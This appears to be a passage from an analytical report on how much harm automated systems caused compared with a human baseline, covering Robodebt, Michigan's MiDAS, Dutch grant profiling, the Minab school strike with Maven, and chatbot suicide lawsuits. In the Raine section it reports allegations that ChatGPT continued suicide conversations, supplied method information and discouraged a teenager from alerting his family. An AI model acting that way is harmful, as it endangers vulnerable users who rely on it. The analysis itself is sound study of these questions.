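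The finding therefore depends on the baseline. Compared with a lawful assessment of Tom's actual pay, the whole debt is harm created by the policy. Compared with staff applying the same unlawful policy by hand, Tom's debt is inherited, and automation increased the total harm by reducing the work needed to apply the policy. The second comparison holds only if the government would have used averaging even when staff had to do the work, and it may well not have, since its aim was to save money.

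### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it could find fraud without any staff involvement. The Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant called Martin, who had to report her part-time pay every week but received it every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer reported the actual pay for each week, the figures didn't match, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. Martin won her case after a year and a half.

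State policy made a false finding very expensive for the person accused. According to a document from the Maryland General Assembly, Michigan charged a penalty of 400% of the alleged fraud, the highest in the country, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes an April 2016 report in which the state's auditor general found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. Without a clear reason for the accusation, someone like Martin could hardly explain that she had only divided by two.

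#### With and without staff

Michigan is unusual because the agency reviewed the fraud findings that the computer made alone separately from those that staff helped make. The figures for the computer-only findings come from a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database, and those for the findings involving staff come from the agency's announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

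| | Computer alone | Computer with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings that were wrong | About 20,900 | 6,872 |
| Error rate | 93% | 47.5% |

If 47.5% of the fully automated findings had been wrong instead of 93%, there would have been about 10,700 false findings instead of 20,900. On that assumption, leaving out the staff added about 10,200 false findings, an excess share of (93 − 47.5)/93, or 49%. The Maryland document instead reports 40,195 findings by the computer alone, 85% of them wrong. That would lower the excess share to 44%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on which figures are right.

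The excess share depends far more on whether the two groups of cases were alike, and they were not assigned at random. Government Technology reports that the automated cases went back as far as 2007, and that old cases were harder to handle partly because the agency had converted the data from an earlier system. If staff would have got 75% of the automated cases wrong, the excess share would fall to 19%. If the agency instead gave staff the harder cases, the excess share would be more than 49%.

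Other features of the comparison also matter:

- The 47.5% was an interim figure from May 2017, when the agency had reviewed only about half of some 28,000 cases.
- The agency reviewed the two groups at different times, and may have applied different standards.
- The computer had identified the cases in both groups. The comparison therefore measures what staff involvement prevented after a flag, and can't show what would have happened without MiDAS. For that, investigators would need the number of false findings before October 2013.

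The comparison also leaves out any false findings that MiDAS added simply by accusing more people than the agency's staff would have.

#### Averaging again

A reversal rate of 47.5% is very high for decisions that involved people. According to the agency's announcement, 72% of the reversals came from cases in which it had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she must have worked in weeks when she reported no wages. This is nearly the same mistake as in Robodebt. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

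Without those reversals, the error rate in the staff's cases falls from 47.5% to about 13%. A ban on averaging might have prevented nearly three-quarters of the false findings in this group while leaving the computer in place. This is an upper estimate. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so a "wrong" finding was often one the agency couldn't support, and some of those claimants may really have hidden earnings.

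Popular accounts blur the difference between people accused of fraud and people wrongly accused. The University of Michigan (2024) says MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. According to the agency, that is roughly the number of people behind all 50,000 fraud findings. The agency also reported that it had upheld 52.5% of the findings with staff involvement that it had reviewed by May 2017.

The fully automated decisions appear to have increased harm compared with a process in which staff took part. Staff and software both followed the agency's practice of averaging, so the false findings it produced in the staff's cases are better described as inherited from policy.

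### The Dutch student grant checks

In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. To find students who falsely claimed to have moved out, DUO, the agency responsible, gave each student a risk score. Students scored higher if they were younger, took a vocational rather than a university course, or lived closer to their parents. The Dutch government stressed in a letter that this profile was rule-based and used no machine learning or AI. According to DataGuidance, the data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense", with no objective justification.

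Neither nationality nor ethnic origin was among the criteria, but a profile can treat groups unequally without them. Suppose there are 10,000 students with a migration background and 10,000 without, and 5% of each group cheat. If 12% of the first group take vocational courses and live near their parents, compared with 4% of the second, DUO will check 1,200 students from one group and 400 from the other. It will catch 60 cheats in the first and 20 in the second. An official who looks only at the results will think the first group cheats more, but the difference is a detection effect, caused by checking three times as many of its students.

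Reporters first noticed the pattern through lawyers who had defended students against DUO. Of 376 such students, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background, according to the auditors at Algorithm Audit. That share doesn't measure how unequal the checks were, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who just pay. In 2024, the national statistics office allowed a better test by supplying data on the origins of students at each stage of the process. The minister concluded that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", according to *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024).

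The profile wasn't the only source of this bias. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that DUO knew by 2010 that the students its staff chose for home visits were mainly vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. Inspectors then talked to neighbours, whose answers could be vague, and DUO used these visits and conversations to justify reclaiming grants. If staff would have chosen the same students without the profile, much of the unequal treatment came from existing practice. DUO could have found out by also checking a random sample of students and comparing them with those the profile selected, but it went years without any evaluation. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested Smart Check for bias before and during its pilot.

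### Did the remedies match the causes?

| Cause | What the authorities did about it |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing repayment (Netherlands) | The Council of State ended it in 2019, and the state compensates victims |
| Nationality in the risk model (Netherlands) | The department stopped the model for good in 2020, and the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million |
| Rigid laws and weak legal protection (Netherlands) | The 2024 inquiry recommended a long list of reforms |
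| Unlawful averaging (Australia) | The government ended it in 2019, refunded the money and paid compensation |
| Poor legal and official scrutiny (Australia) | The government accepted the Royal Commission's 56 recommendations, some only in principle |
| Fraud findings without staff (Michigan) | Since August 2015, trained staff have had to make them |
| Wage averaging (Michigan) | The US Department of Labor disallowed it |
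| An unjustified profile (Dutch student grants) | The minister suspended it and ordered random checks |

Michigan's best-known reform put people back in charge of fraud findings. The agency's figures suggest that this would have helped, but might have left almost half of the findings wrong if staff had kept averaging wages. The federal ban on averaging has received less attention but may have done as much good. In *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (Bridge Michigan, 2021), a lawyer described still getting daily calls from people with similar problems. Bridge Michigan later reported that the state had awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. People who sued over false accusations are sharing a $20 million settlement.

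The Dutch case is a warning against relying on human review. Dienst Toeslagen now says staff must always assess the applications a model selects, but staff always did so under the old model too, and it was their decisions that ruined people. Ending the all-or-nothing approach dealt with the cause of the largest losses. The fine, which Computable reported, dealt with the misuse of nationality data. Much less has been done about the laws and incentives that the 2024 committee criticised, and the committee warned that the same patterns remained and that more scandals could follow.

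Dutch compensation is generous and makes little attempt to trace causes. By the end of 2025 the authorities had assessed nearly all of the more than 69,000 parents who had applied. Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000, and about 60% received exactly that. The same rules apply whether a model, a tip or a group investigation led to the check, so parents don't have to prove how officials picked them, which few could do. But some payments may exceed the loss, and in July 2026 the finance ministry answered questions from parliament about this in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2026). In December 2024 the government still hadn't decided whether to compensate people for the use of the model itself.

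Australia's settlement matches the causes much more closely. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million in compensation, $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs, on top of the refunds and about $112 million from an earlier settlement. The New Daily (2026) counts about 125,000 registered claimants, who would receive an average of roughly $3,500 each after $35 million goes to the firm that funded the litigation.

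A claimant's payment depends largely on what she would have owed without averaging. If averaging produced the whole debt and the government collected any of it, she can receive $1,750 without proving a loss. If a proper calculation later showed that she owed at least as much as the government had collected, she can receive $1,000 only if she shows that the false debt harmed her. People get nothing if they answered the first letter with their real income and officials then calculated their debts from it. Claimants with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. If a false debt helped to cause someone's death, close relatives who became ill as a result can also claim.

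The court also allowed the claimants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which would have required them to prove that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That claim concerns the officials' state of mind, so it would have been much the same if clerks had done the averaging by hand. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about $1 billion in false debts that the government never collected, which would make the real cost lower. The government never had a legal right to the savings that ministers had hoped for.

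For student grants, random checks remove the profile's bias from selection, but inspectors can still treat students unequally during home visits. A state commission has since advised the government to stop profiling and either check people at random or check everyone. The commission argued that this would also lower the risk of having to pay for another repair operation, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. DUO is nevertheless working on a new system for detecting misuse of the grant.

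## Case: the missile strike on a school in Minab

The US military investigated its own missile strike on a school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Unlike the findings of the inquiries into benefits systems, its report still appears to be unpublished as of early December 2026, so outsiders have had to work out the cause mostly from leaks. As these came out over seven months, blame shifted from AI to an old database, and then partly back to AI.

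On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school twice during morning lessons. The second missile hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. Iranian officials first reported at least 175 dead, and Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, cites independent investigators who counted 157.

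### How the explanation changed

People suspected AI early on because they had just learned how much the military was using it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and lets officers plan a strike in minutes. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise documents. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how much the military had relied on AI in Iran. This gave people reason to ask about AI, but it didn't show that AI had picked the school.

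On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding from the military's investigation. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The data labelled the school as a military target because the building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, and officials thought it unlikely. They didn't yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

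A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) went further, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that the US had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The article is better evidence about the usual procedure than about this target, because much of their account describes how targeting normally works, and the experts Albergotti consulted didn't know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images of Minab.

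By July, the Los Angeles Times had reported that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. CNN reported in July that the military had bypassed warnings and that the standard intelligence review after the strike had not gone ahead. It quoted an official who accused Central Command of having "locked down the investigation".

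In September, Bloomberg reported that the military's unpublished review cited stale intelligence, staff cuts and too much trust in Maven's recommendations. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV adds in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) that US officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible.

AI was first suspected of choosing the school, but the September claim was that people had trusted Maven when they should have checked. That claim is compatible with the old database entry, because an officer who trusts a system too much is less likely to notice that its data are out of date.

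### What officials have said on the record

The US government has said very little publicly. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June, President Trump said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. Lotz (2026) quotes both statements in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. In these statements, neither man explained how the school became a target or said whether AI was to blame.

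The UN mission published the fullest official findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It also found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly. US officials didn't respond to the mission's requests for information, and the White House and State Department rejected its conclusions. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

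Unnamed people are therefore the source for nearly all of the military's side of the story, including the bad coordinates, the analyst's note and the excessive trust in Maven. Several outlets report that the data was outdated, which makes that claim more credible, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story of 15 October that the report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

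### Would a person have made the same mistake?

Santoro's reading of Minab depends on the claim that a person relying on the same entry would also have made a mistake. Decent evidence supports this. People reviewed the building and left the entry unchanged. In 1999, long before Maven, the CIA used outdated maps to identify a target in Belgrade, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site.

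But officers at Central Command set the coordinates for Minab, so comparing a person with a machine is misleading. The useful comparison is between officers who have Maven and officers who don't. "The same mistake" then depends on how many targets they have, how long they can spend on each, and what a check involves. A simple model of the chance that an error in the database gets through is

$$P(\text{missed}) = 1 - s\,\min\{1,\; C/N\}$$

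N is the number of targets, C is the number that staff have time to check properly, and s is the chance that a proper check catches an error. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 analysts each have 24 working hours before the strikes and need two hours per target, so C is 240. If s is 80% and N is 200, they can check every target and they miss 20% of the errors. If N rises to 1,000 with the same database and analysts, they can check only 24% of the targets and they miss about 81% of the errors.

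If the longer list existed only because of Maven, the shorter list would have had at least a 75% chance of saving a school that analysts missed on the longer one, by the same formula as for the deleted database. If commanders would have attacked 1,000 targets anyway, Maven did not contribute to the strike by making the list longer.

The real numbers don't show which of these is closer to the truth. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and that the military hit more than 3,000 in the first days. But according to The New York Times, Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers and doesn't directly create targets. It isn't public whether the school was among Maven's suggestions. The Guards' navy was also a top target, so even a much shorter list might well have included the base next to the school, with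 its outdated boundary.

The claim also depends on the assumption that a person would have looked only at the database entry. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old Defense Intelligence Agency data with newer imagery. The New York Times found satellite images of the school that showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti fairly points out that reviewers who didn't compare new photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the entry.

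The Decoder reports that the military used seven-year-old images, which would date from about 2019. A fence had separated the school from the base by 2016, and the analyst noticed the changes in 2019. If those dates are right, the images probably showed the school already fenced off from the base, so their age can't fully explain the mistake.

The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

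Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. That standard is stricter than a baseline of what a busy officer would probably have done. Even if people would have failed in the same way, they might not have met the legal standard.

The UN mission said that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. If so, the US had a more recent reason to attack, and the old database entry was only part of the information behind the decision.

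On the present evidence, a hurried officer who trusted the entry would probably have made the same mistake, but one with time to do the expected checks would probably have had a good chance of catching it.

### Which findings the evidence allows

If Maven handled this target at all, inherited harm is the best supported finding. The wrong label existed before the war, and officers working from the same database at the same speed would probably have passed it on without Maven. If officers took the target from an old list and Maven had no part in the decision, then AI was used in the campaign but didn't contribute to the strike on the school.

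Maven plausibly increased the harm, but this is unproved. It could have done so by lengthening the target list, shortening the time spent on each target, or making officers less inclined to question what they saw. Bloomberg's account of the review supports the last of these. To measure the effect, investigators would need the rate of wrong targets in comparable operations without Maven, and records of who checked the Minab target and when.

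The evidence also allows a finding of exposed failure, although the government already knew about the problems. The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its planned replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office had flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The deaths and the investigation brought them to wide public attention, and the suspicion of AI probably helped by making reporters look closely at how the military chooses targets.

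There is no good public evidence that AI created this harm. That would require something like a language model inventing a military site where the database listed none.

### Two databases, two labels

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* and the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* describe the same strike very differently.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
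| AI's part in the strike | "Reportedly implicated" | "Caused a fatal targeting error" |
| Systems named | Maven and Claude | "Reportedly Claude" |
| Deaths | At least 150 | 165 to 180 |
| Classification | Incident | Hazard, a category for harm that could plausibly happen |

The AI Incident Database's wording is suitably cautious. It lists Palantir and Anthropic only as alleged developers, mentions the possibly outdated data, and links to a Guardian article which argues that AI was wrongly blamed. But software has also classified the incident under a separate scheme, which gives the main cause simply as "AI". A researcher who counted incidents by that field would count Minab as an AI failure without seeing the caution in the title.

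The OECD entry contradicts itself. Its AI-generated summary attributes the deaths to an AI system, but its explanation for the "hazard" label is that no direct harm has occurred. This is probably because the monitor grouped the strike with news about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The entry is based on six Italian articles from 18 and 19 March, only one of which the monitor classified as describing an incident. A week before these articles appeared, officials had told The New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause. The OECD warns that the monitor's information doesn't represent the organization's official views.

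### What changed afterwards

Most of the publicly reported responses are plans or proposals, and some began before the strike.

| Reported cause | Reported response |
|---|---|
| An old database that depends on manual entries | MARS, the automated replacement, already planned and still delayed |
| The analyst's note in an unconnected tool | Experts propose linking the systems, and the Pentagon has announced an initiative on AI agents |
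| Nobody caught the error before the strike | Experts propose automatic comparison with public maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch |
| Staff cuts | The Pentagon has explored restoring part of its civilian-protection programme |
| Too much trust in Maven | No specific change reported |

Linking the systems would address the cause of the failure most directly, because the people choosing targets could then have seen the 2019 note. Comparing each target with public maps might have identified the school even if the analyst had never written the note. Neither fix would require Maven to choose targets differently.

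But more automation could make excessive trust worse. Public maps omit some schools, and an officer who sees that the software found no mismatch may feel even less need to check. Requiring staff to vet targets, and giving them enough time to do it, would address that problem more directly, but the reported changes don't include this.

Lotz cites an August NPR report as the source for the plan for the civilian-protection programme. According to Crust News, Hegseth had moved to repeal civilian-protection requirements before the strike. Restoring part of the programme would help with the reported staff cuts only if it brought back people who check targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first head, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades. He said the jobs were already hard to fill in 2017.

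## Proving causation in court when a weakness was already there

A civil court can order both sides to hand over their records, which no outsider has been able to do for the Minab strike. It must then decide the case even if the records leave room for doubt. The claimant usually wins if she shows that the defendant more likely than not caused her injury. A defendant who finds an earlier weakness, such as an illness or a faulty record, can argue that it would have caused the same injury anyway.

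### What an earlier weakness changes

Suppose the woman whom the clinic sent home sues, and the court compares the triage model with the nurse. If there is only a 30% chance that using the model instead of the nurse caused her harm, she fails the but-for test and gets nothing. At 51%, she would have received full damages. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance in medical cases, which would give her about 30% of her damages, but California's courts have refused to do so.

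California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause. The state's standard jury instructions usually include a but-for test as well, by adding that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave that sentence out when two independent causes would each have been enough to cause the harm, as with the two programs that flagged Ana.

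A victim's unusual vulnerability is no defence, because a wrongdoer takes the victim as he finds him. In *Vosburg v. Putney*, a Wisconsin case of 1891, a schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate on a shin that an earlier injury had already damaged, and the classmate lost the use of the leg. The kicker was liable for the whole injury, although he could not have foreseen it. The rule applies only once the claimant has proved that the defendant's act caused the injury. If the claimant was already ill and the defendant made the illness worse, the defendant pays only for the worsening, not for the harm that already existed.

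A later act by someone other than the defendant can also break the chain of causation, usually if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. Courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act because the person chose it. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court made an exception for negligence that causes a mental illness leading to an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. Hospitals and jails can be liable too, since they have a duty to protect the people in their care. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a young man had no duty to prevent his suicide. A chatbot company can argue that it is more like the pastors than the hospital. Families can answer that they are suing over what the product did as well as what it failed to prevent.

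### The doubled-risk rule

Claimants often have little evidence about their own case beyond a statistic. In 1995 a federal appeals court considered claims from families who blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's limb defects (*Daubert v. Merrell Dow*). Such defects also occur without the drug, so the court required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk.

The reasoning uses the excess share. If RR is the relative risk, or the rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, then

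$$\text{excess share} = 1 - \frac{1}{RR}, \qquad \text{which is above } \tfrac12 \text{ only if } RR > 2$$

If a drug raises the rate of a defect from 4 to 10 in 10,000, the relative risk is 2.5 and the excess share is 60%, so the drug looks like the probable cause in a typical case. If the rate rises only from 4 to 6, the excess share is 33%, and every claimant loses even though the drug injured at least one in three of them.

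The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected since the late 1980s that a court needs the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the exposure, and that the excess share is only a lower bound on it. In the invented rollout where the AI raised the rate of harm from 5% to 8%, the relative risk is 1.6, so a doubled-risk rule would reject every claim. But if the AI also prevented harm to enough other people, more than half of the harms that occurred would not have happened without it.

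Relative risk can also miss harm when an exposure makes a disease start earlier. If 100 workers would all have developed a disease at 65, and a chemical brings it on at 55, a study that counts cases by age 70 would find 100 with the chemical and 100 without it. The relative risk would be 1, even though each exposed worker lost ten healthy years.

The doubling rule can also be too generous, because people who take a drug may differ from those who don't in ways that raise their risk. Its defenders can fairly reply that courts need some protection against weak statistics, and that a small average effect alone doesn't prove much about an individual claimant. Other courts treat a doubled risk as one piece of evidence among several. New Jersey's supreme court did so in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), where the relative risk of colon cancer from asbestos was about 1.55. A claimant whose statistics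 fell short of doubling could add evidence about her own exposure and exclude other causes.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the relative risk of suicide for chatbot users. The families who are suing rely on records of individual conversations instead.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In testimony to the US Senate, Raine and Raine (2025) said ChatGPT had spent months coaching their son towards suicide. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, make the more modest legal claim that defects in the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, were "a substantial factor" in his death.

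The lawyers' account of causation begins with the model's memory, human-like manner and constant agreement, which they say made Adam dependent on it and drew him away from his family. They say the model continued the conversation when he raised suicide, gave him information about methods, and discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign. They also say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

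The lawyers use an earlier version of the product as a baseline. According to the complaint, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when OpenAI released it in 2022. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content, but told the model to take extra care. The lawyers add that ChatGPT still refused copyright requests outright, so OpenAI knew how to build such refusals.

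The plaintiffs also point to the rise in Adam's use that followed, from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, and to a tenfold increase in his messages with self-harm language. This fits their account, but a boy whose mental health was getting worse for other reasons might also have turned to the chatbot more. The complaint itself dates the first discussions of methods to January, before the February change. The May 2024 change came before Adam started using ChatGPT regularly, so his chats can't be used for a comparison with the old rule.

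Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. The chatbot's count may include messages that urged him to get help, so it can't show how often the chatbot encouraged suicide.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025, saying that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had told ChatGPT he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

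Nobody seriously disputes that Adam was already at risk. The family's own complaint quotes him as telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. If OpenAI argues that a less vulnerable boy would have survived the same conversations, that is no defense, because a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even when the victim was unusually vulnerable. If OpenAI argues instead that Adam would have died at about the same time without the alleged defects, proving that would defeat the claim.

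The family can reply that he had lived with these thoughts for about five years, so something else must explain why he died when he did. An investigator would make the same check on the broad permissions at Amazon. The timing is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, since the risk of suicide rises during adolescence and other things in his life may also have changed.

Counterfactual replay could help with part of the question. Experts could restore the conversations, put the old refusal rule back, and measure how often the model declines to continue. But replay could not show what Adam would have done after a refusal. He might have talked to a parent, stopped looking, or found the same information elsewhere, and a jury would have to judge which was most likely.

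Both sides can also use the 100 referrals. They are evidence that the product directed him to help, and that OpenAI's systems could recognise a crisis. Their effect depends on what came before and after them, which most outsiders can't check. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. It later reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

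OpenAI's other defence is misuse. Its court filing, quoted by Gizmodo, lists "unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the possible causes. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will find this hard to show for conversations about suicide, because it had written instructions on how ChatGPT should handle them. The defence may be stronger if there is evidence that a user deliberately got round a safeguard.

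### Where the chatbot cases stand

Raine was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, but a family had already sued Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in that earlier case let most of the family's claims proceed. The judge also rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. The companies in that case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused the death.

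In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco County Superior Court, 3 February 2026), a judge grouped 12 California suits against OpenAI, including Raine, and paused them until a single judge could take over. The Raines had opposed this. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused a death.

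The main legal dispute so far is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from strict product liability. Under strict liability, a claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The families could still sue for negligence, and they would have to prove causation either way.

Grouping the suits lets the families share evidence about the design, but each person's history is different. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a claimant with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. He says the illness came first and the chatbot made it worse, so a court might have to separate the chatbot's effects from those of the illness when it calculates damages.

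In April 2026 a federal judge let another suit continue on behalf of a man who had killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the ruling was about whether his estate could sue while his mother's estate had its own case in state court, not about causation.

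Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. The states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This may be easier to prove than the families' case, because consumer-protection laws often let a state seek penalties for misleading claims without showing that the claims caused a particular death.

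### Why counting conversations isn't enough

In a September 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He reasoned that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide and that about 10% of the world uses ChatGPT. The family's lawyers quote his estimate in their complaint.

That is the number we would expect if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The calculation would give the same answer if ChatGPT saved hundreds of people a week or led to hundreds of deaths, because it applies everybody else's death rate to users. It also doesn't show that these people had discussed suicide with the chatbot.

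In October 2025, OpenAI published a better count, estimating that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. A change in the chatbot's behaviour could affect all of them, but many would have had these thoughts without the chatbot. To measure its effect, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who didn't use it or who used a different version.

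The research of 2025 and 2026 comes closer, although none of it measures deaths:

- Fortune (2025) describes a study in which Ryan McBain and colleagues put questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three regularly refused the six riskiest questions. They were less consistent on indirect ones, and ChatGPT answered some that McBain thought should have been warning signs. The study tested answers and did not follow any users.
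- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.
- Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed about 21,000 people. Daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. This survey did have a comparison group, but depressed people may simply turn to chatbots more often.

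The last of these, a survey, measured depression at one moment, so it couldn't establish how much chatbots change the risk of suicide even if it had found an increase of 300% instead of 30%. A lawyer who used it in a court with a doubled-risk rule would probably lose for the wrong reason, because 30% is far below the 100% increase the rule requires.

Testing directly whether a chatbot increases suicides would be difficult. If 10 in 100,000 people a year die by suicide, researchers would need to follow two groups of more than four million people each for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 20% increase. They also couldn't ethically assign people to a more dangerous chatbot. But OpenAI has enough users to give an added protection to a random group of them and compare outcomes. A group of clinicians recommended one in a September 2025 open letter, which the Raines' lawyers cite. When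 a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT would immediately tell them that it isn't human and direct them to somebody they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line. Researchers could measure whether more people contacted the line, but they would need health records to learn whether fewer came to harm.

### When the tool only advises

A company can also accept that its system gave bad advice but argue that a person made the decision. In 2023 the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, an American insurer, over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the insurer used the algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved, according to *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026). UnitedHealth replies that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers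 made every coverage decision.

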